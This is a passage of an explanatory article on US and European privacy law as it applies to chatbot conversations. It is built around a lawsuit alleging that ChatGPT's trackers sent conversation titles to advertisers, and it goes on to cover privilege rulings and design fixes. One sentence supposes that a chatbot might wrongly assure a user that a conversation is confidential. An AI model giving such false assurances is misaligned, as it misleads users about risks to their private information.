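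The man's legal protection depends partly on who provides the chatbot, even if the software is the same. If a hospital offers its patients a chatbot and signs a HIPAA contract with the company that runs it, that company must protect what patients write. The man has no such protection when he uses his own ChatGPT account at home. Financial information is treated similarly. It can be a crime for a tax preparer to disclose a customer's income, but the law against this doesn't obviously apply to OpenAI when someone asks ChatGPT whether they earn too much for a tax credit.

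Lawmakers protected what people tell doctors and lawyers because people have to reveal private things to get their help, and because the state can license and discipline those professions. Giving chatbot conversations less protection is harder to justify when millions of people ask a chatbot the same questions.

### Regulators and laws that partly fill the gap

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most companies, including ones that HIPAA doesn't cover. In February 2023, it accused GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, of telling Facebook, Google and others about users' medications and health conditions. The agency said GoodRx had uploaded lists of people who had bought particular drugs so that it could show them ads on Facebook. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp, an online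 counselling service, accepted a similar ban a month later.

Both companies had promised users more privacy than they allegedly provided. The Commission could view OpenAI's former denial of targeted advertising the same way if it found that chat titles had reached Meta for that purpose. But individuals can't sue under the Commission's main law, so ChatGPT users would have to wait for the Commission to act.

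Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over its statements about ChatGPT's safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that some of the suits, such as Montana's, also include claims about data collection under state privacy laws.

Washington has one of the strongest state laws on health data. Its My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers companies that aren't medical providers and includes health information inferred from other data. A company needs consent to share this information unless sharing it is necessary to provide the service, and individuals can sue. If a browser in Seattle sent "Breast Lump Concerns" to Meta, the user might have a claim under that law that users in most other states would lack.

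California relies more on people opting out. Its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, treats information about health, sexual orientation, immigration status and financial accounts as sensitive, according to *AB 1542*, the California Legislature's analysis of a bill to strengthen the law. Companies may sell or share such information until the person objects. The financial category covers account details rather than money troubles, so a conversation titled "Credit Card Debt Help" probably wouldn't count as sensitive.

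The bill would have banned the sale and sharing of sensitive information altogether, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 27 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1542* (2026). The Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group, had asked for the veto in a letter, *AB 1542* (2026), objecting that the ban would apply even when people had agreed to share their data. That was a reasonable concern, although the final text kept an existing exception for information that consumers direct a company to disclose.

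The ban might not have covered ChatGPT's titles anyway. The bill would have added the ban to a section of the law that covers sensitive information only if a company collects or uses it to infer characteristics about someone. OpenAI says it doesn't do this, so it could have argued that the ban didn't apply, even if Meta later drew such inferences. Connecticut, Maryland, Oregon and Virginia already ban the sale of certain sensitive information, according to Consumer Reports, which supported the California bill.

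European law bases protection on the type of information rather than on who holds it. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits companies from processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the EU's highest court ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy counted as health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else.

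This is almost the opposite of the American ruling on hospitals' public web pages, where the judge reasoned that no one can tell from a page visit whether the reader is the patient. Under the European approach, "Breast Lump Concerns" would probably be health data even if a husband had asked. But debt isn't on the European list either, and Couture's class includes only US residents.

Regulators outside the US have so far focused more on how OpenAI trains its models. Four Canadian privacy regulators published the results of a joint investigation, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* (2026), a week before Couture sued. PPC Land reports that they found ChatGPT hadn't complied with privacy law from the outset, but the investigation concerned training data, not tracking code.

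### SB 690 and the future of CIPA

A California bill, SB 690, could have greatly weakened CIPA in 2026. It originally exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the law's bans on wiretapping, eavesdropping and recording, and advertising trackers would probably have qualified. The state Senate passed that version 35 to 0.

The bill's supporters pointed to real abuses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, the Alliance for Legal Fairness, as saying that lawsuits against California businesses had risen from about 600 to 4,000 in 18 months. One lawyer had targeted about 40 plumbing and air-conditioning companies on behalf of another lawyer, who had visited their websites but never been a customer. The pen register provision, section 638.51, was especially easy to sue under because it can cover a site that only collects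 IP addresses.

In its July analysis, the committee called the exemption too blunt because it could also protect companies that had committed real privacy violations. It said pen register cases usually involve harmless technical violations, while cases under sections 631 and 632 "often involve highly offensive intrusions". The bill's author agreed to change only the rules on pen registers, and Newsom signed the narrower version on 30 September.

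Under the final text of California's SB 690 (GovBuddy, *SB 690*, 2026), only the state's attorney general can sue a private company over a pen register on a website or app. The change also applies to pending claims in suits filed up to two years before the law takes effect. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) calculate in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* that this affects suits filed after 1 January 2025.

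The reform doesn't affect Couture's claims under sections 631 and 632. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) explains that plaintiffs can still sue if they can show that a tracker collected the contents of a communication. But Couture can no longer add a pen register claim.

Ortiz (2026) argues in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street’s outrage against California privacy law* that small businesses were the public face of the campaign, but the new law also protects large technology companies from lawsuits. Newsom, however, urged lawmakers to go further and cover more claims about website tracking, according to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*. In his signing message, quoted by WilmerHale, he wrote that other old parts of CIPA are "also susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants".

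An attempt to amend section 631 stalled in 2025, as Pan and colleagues point out, so another change may not come soon. If it does, lawmakers could apply it to pending cases, as they did with pen registers, and Couture could lose a claim without a ruling on its merits.

Plaintiffs' lawyers are also filing more suits over cookie banners that fail to honour people's choices. Most have survived motions to dismiss, according to Pan and colleagues, although a few judges have recently sided with companies. The Madrid researchers found that ChatGPT sent titles to Google even after users had rejected cookies. This could support such a suit, but Couture's four original claims don't include fraud or deception.

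### Courts, contractors and advertisers

Conversations can leave a user's control through court orders as well as trackers. In November 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a copyright case. The newspaper had asked for 1.4 billion, according to LLMBase.

OpenAI publicly objected to the demand, describing what users entrust to it as "among the most sensitive information in your digital life". Its lawyers wrote in a letter to the judge, quoted by Willison (2025), that courts don't let people suing Google dig through the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless upheld the order in January 2026. He reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that the company kept them lawfully, unlike secretly recorded phone calls. That distinction could help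 Couture, since she alleges something closer to secret recording.

People also read some of the conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers to real prompts. The contractors may see whole conversations, but not usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. On 16 September, two users filed the proposed class action over "strangers" reviewing private chats.

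Other companies besides OpenAI use human review. Anthropic told Cox that it does so to improve its models, and Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some projects may see certain personal information.

A contractor may read everything someone wrote about their marriage without knowing who they are, although the details could give them away. Requiring companies to remove names would therefore help little. The trackers allegedly sent Meta only a few words, but with a Facebook ID attached. A rule that protected only the full text of conversations would not cover that data.

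OpenAI can choose ads to show inside ChatGPT by analysing conversations itself, without sending them to anyone, and it says advertisers don't see what people write. PPC Land reports that businesses have been able to buy these ads through a self-service system since early May 2026. Wiretapping laws would probably not prevent OpenAI from using conversations this way, because it is a party to them. A victory for Couture could therefore encourage AI companies to keep advertising in-house. Fewer companies would then hold users' data, but the data could still influence what users see.

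Children will have somewhat more protection in California, where Newsom also signed a bill that limits targeted advertising to them on companion chatbots, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

### Could a conversation be privileged?

A legal privilege lets someone withhold a communication from a court, even if it is relevant evidence. Two rulings from February 2026 show that courts have not settled how privilege applies to chatbots.

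In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman accused of fraud had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare documents about his defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff, who also wrote the *Popa* decision about the pet shop website, ruled that prosecutors could use the documents. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to consult it. Rakoff also found that Heppner couldn't reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to share what users typed with others, including the government.

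In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself in an employment case used ChatGPT to prepare it. Her former employer wanted to see her prompts, but a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make her hand them over. He treated the prompts as protected work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, and considered ChatGPT a tool rather than another person. Sharing work product with a tool doesn't forfeit the protection, because the opponent still doesn't have the material.

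The two rulings can be reconciled, since Warner was acting as her own lawyer and Heppner wasn't. Neither judge protected ordinary conversations about health or money. OpenAI could use Rakoff's comments on privacy policies against Couture's section 632 claim, which also depends on what users could reasonably expect. Couture could reply that someone who expects a company to answer a subpoena doesn't necessarily expect it to send conversation topics to Facebook.

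In June 2025, after a court ordered OpenAI to retain users' conversations, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a stronger protection that he calls "AI privilege" (Mink, 2025, *OpenAI's big privacy problem*). He thinks talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer.

*Against an AI Privilege*, an essay by the law professor Ira Robbins that Rakoff cited in *Heppner*, argues that existing privileges depend on a trusting relationship between people. Unlike a lawyer, ChatGPT has no licence to lose and owes no duties to a client, and OpenAI hasn't accepted a doctor's obligations. A broad privilege could hide evidence of crimes or make it harder for people to prove that a chatbot had harmed them. It would also benefit OpenAI, because courts could demand less of its data.

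The proposal wouldn't solve the problem Couture describes. A privilege limits what courts can see, but doesn't by itself stop a company from giving information to advertisers. Doctors have a separate duty of confidentiality, which is the part of the comparison that would matter to her. Altman could consistently support both a privilege and a duty of confidentiality, but OpenAI is arguing in court that users agreed to let it disclose their prompts.

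### Three possible outcomes

If Judge Huff dismisses the case because users consented, other AI companies could protect themselves by disclosing in a general policy that prompts may go to outside companies. Few users would learn anything from such a policy. A clear warning, such as a message that Facebook will receive the topic of the conversation, would inform people better but might stop them from confiding in the chatbot.

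Batt (2026), in *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*, identifies the same incentive in the dropped suit against Perplexity. She argues that companies could overcome all of the claims in such cases by asking for informed consent, but may test how little consent the law requires because they fear discouraging users. She also points out that a chatbot might wrongly assure someone that their conversation is confidential, which no policy can fully prevent. It is unclear whether a court would hold the company to that assurance.

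A ruling based on consent would at least make the wording of privacy policies matter more, because companies could hardly disown the promises in them. Regulators could still act against a company that broke those promises.

Huff could instead dismiss the invasion of privacy claim and let the wiretap claims continue. She would then accept, at this stage, that wiretap law can protect a conversation's title whatever its subject. A chatbot company that sent titles to advertising companies could face claims of $5,000 per violation under CIPA, whether the conversations were about recipes or cancer. Its simplest response would be to remove the trackers from every conversation. If only the CIPA claims survived, only Californians could collect damages, but companies would probably change their websites for everyone because maintaining two versions costs more.

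Standing makes this result less likely than it sounds. If Huff decided that Couture's titles weren't private enough for an invasion of privacy, OpenAI would argue that they weren't private enough to injure her either. That argument, if it succeeded, would end the whole case in federal court. The wiretap claims would be safer if the privacy claim failed for another reason, for example because Huff saw the sharing as disclosure and not intrusion.

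The third possibility is that the privacy claim survives as well. Huff would then be accepting that a reasonable person could find it highly offensive for a chatbot company to reveal what people ask about. That reasoning could extend to cases without interception, such as a chatbot company selling a year of stored conversations to a data broker. Wiretapping law might not apply, because the messages would no longer be in transit, but users could argue that the sale was just as offensive. Intrusion claims are also available in most states, whereas only about a dozen require everyone's consent to a recording.

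The strength of this broader claim depends on the subject of each conversation, so OpenAI could ask to see what the named plaintiffs had discussed and dispute how private it was. Couture might have to show her opponents the rest of her conversations to win compensation for the exposure of a few words. A judge can restrict who sees such evidence, but people may still be unwilling to come forward about an abortion or an addiction.

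In the second and third outcomes, Huff would have decided only that the claims were good enough to continue. OpenAI could still win later, or settle. A settlement could include changes to ChatGPT's website, but it would leave the legal questions unanswered.

### How far would a ruling reach?

Huff is a trial judge, so no other judge has to follow her decisions, even in the same courthouse. Other judges may still find her reasoning persuasive. Lawyers would quote it, because few courts have considered what a chatbot website may legally send to advertising companies.

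An appeal would make more difference. If the Ninth Circuit published an opinion, federal trial judges throughout its region would have to follow it. But CIPA is a California law, so the California Supreme Court has the final say on what it means. Until that court rules, the state's lower courts can disagree with federal judges.

The effect on other users depends on when the case ends. If Huff dismisses it before certifying a class, her decision binds Couture but not the millions of people Couture hoped to represent. Saje Lim or anyone else could try again, although they would face the same arguments. After certification, a judgment would bind every class member who hadn't opted out, whether Couture won or lost. A court order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, though Google and Anthropic could treat it as a warning.

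### Chatbots that reveal less

AI companies can act before a ruling. The tests of ChatGPT's website suggest that a few design choices would have prevented most of the alleged disclosures at a modest cost.

| Design choice | What it would prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same neutral title for every conversation page | Trackers collecting the topic from the page title | People can't tell their tabs apart or search their browser history by topic |
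| No outside trackers on conversation pages | Outside companies collecting topics, addresses and cookies there | The company knows less about which ads bring in active users |
| In-house analytics | A vendor reusing the data | Engineers have to build and maintain it |
| Outside trackers only after a user agrees | Collection from people who ignore or reject the banner | Many people won't agree, so the data is less complete |
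| Filtering out sensitive topics | Collection of the titles that the filter recognises | The filter makes mistakes |

The easiest change is to give pages neutral titles. ChatGPT could still show descriptive titles in its list of past conversations, where people need them most. But a company that made only this change would be relying on its trackers' default behaviour. A script on a page can usually read the rest of the page, so a tracker configured differently could collect the topic from the list, or even the conversation.

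Removing the trackers from conversation pages is more reliable. A company could do this without giving up advertising, because it could still use trackers on its home page or after someone signs up. Intuit did something similar when it restricted the Meta Pixel on TurboTax to the login page. OpenAI would still learn that an ad had produced a new account, without the ad company learning what the new user talked about.

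Moving the tracking to a company's own servers is a more doubtful solution. The company could choose which data to send, which is better than letting outside code collect it directly. But, as with Meta's Conversions API, researchers who record browser traffic couldn't check what the company sent. An outside audit could replace some of that scrutiny if the company paid for one and published the results.

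None of these changes would protect stored conversations from courts or contractors. LLMBase reports that OpenAI plans to encrypt messages on users' devices, which could make stored copies unreadable to the company. ChatGPT would still have to read a message to answer it. Encryption could also make it harder for OpenAI to detect misuse or recognise someone in danger. Deleting conversations sooner would be simpler, but many people like being able to return to old ones.

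### Every conversation, or only some subjects?

Companies and lawmakers could treat all conversations as sensitive, or protect only those about subjects such as health. Wiretapping laws take the first approach. Washington's health data law and the European rules take the second, as do the AI companies' advertising policies. When OpenAI announced ads in January 2026, it said they wouldn't appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Meta said in 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads, but not those about religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other subjects.

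Protecting only particular subjects has the advantage of focusing on serious harm. Hardly anyone suffers if Meta learns that they asked about the Super Bowl, but disclosing a diagnosis could affect someone's job or marriage. Free chatbots also need income, and ads based on recipes or holiday plans are a fairly harmless way to provide it. CIPA attaches large fixed damages even to harmless data, which has led to thousands of suits, with plumbers and bakeries among those paying to settle.

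But the lists leave out a lot. The main ones omit debt, although Couture names money among the private subjects she discussed. A conversation about leaving a violent husband might not fit any listed category, even though few disclosures could be more dangerous. A filter based on topic would also miss private facts that people mention in translations and letters. To apply the lists, a company has to analyse every conversation for signs of illness or sexuality, which creates the kind of record that people may not want to exist.

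Harmless topics can also be revealing in combination. If someone asks about folic acid, then morning sickness, then maternity leave, an advertiser can infer that she is probably pregnant, even if no single title reveals it. And people can't easily adjust what they say to a list they have never seen. A rule that nothing about a conversation goes to advertising companies would be easier to understand and check.

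For the sharing that Couture alleges, the simple rule seems better. ChatGPT can answer people without telling Meta what they are asking about, and OpenAI's reported removal of the trackers that collected titles has done no obvious harm to the service. The argument for distinguishing between subjects is stronger for compensation. Lawmakers could forbid chatbot companies from sending any conversation's title or text to advertisers without clear consent, but let judges award more for the disclosure of a cancer diagnosis than of a football score. The federal Wiretap Act already gives judges some of that discretion, but CIPA does not, as one California court reads it.
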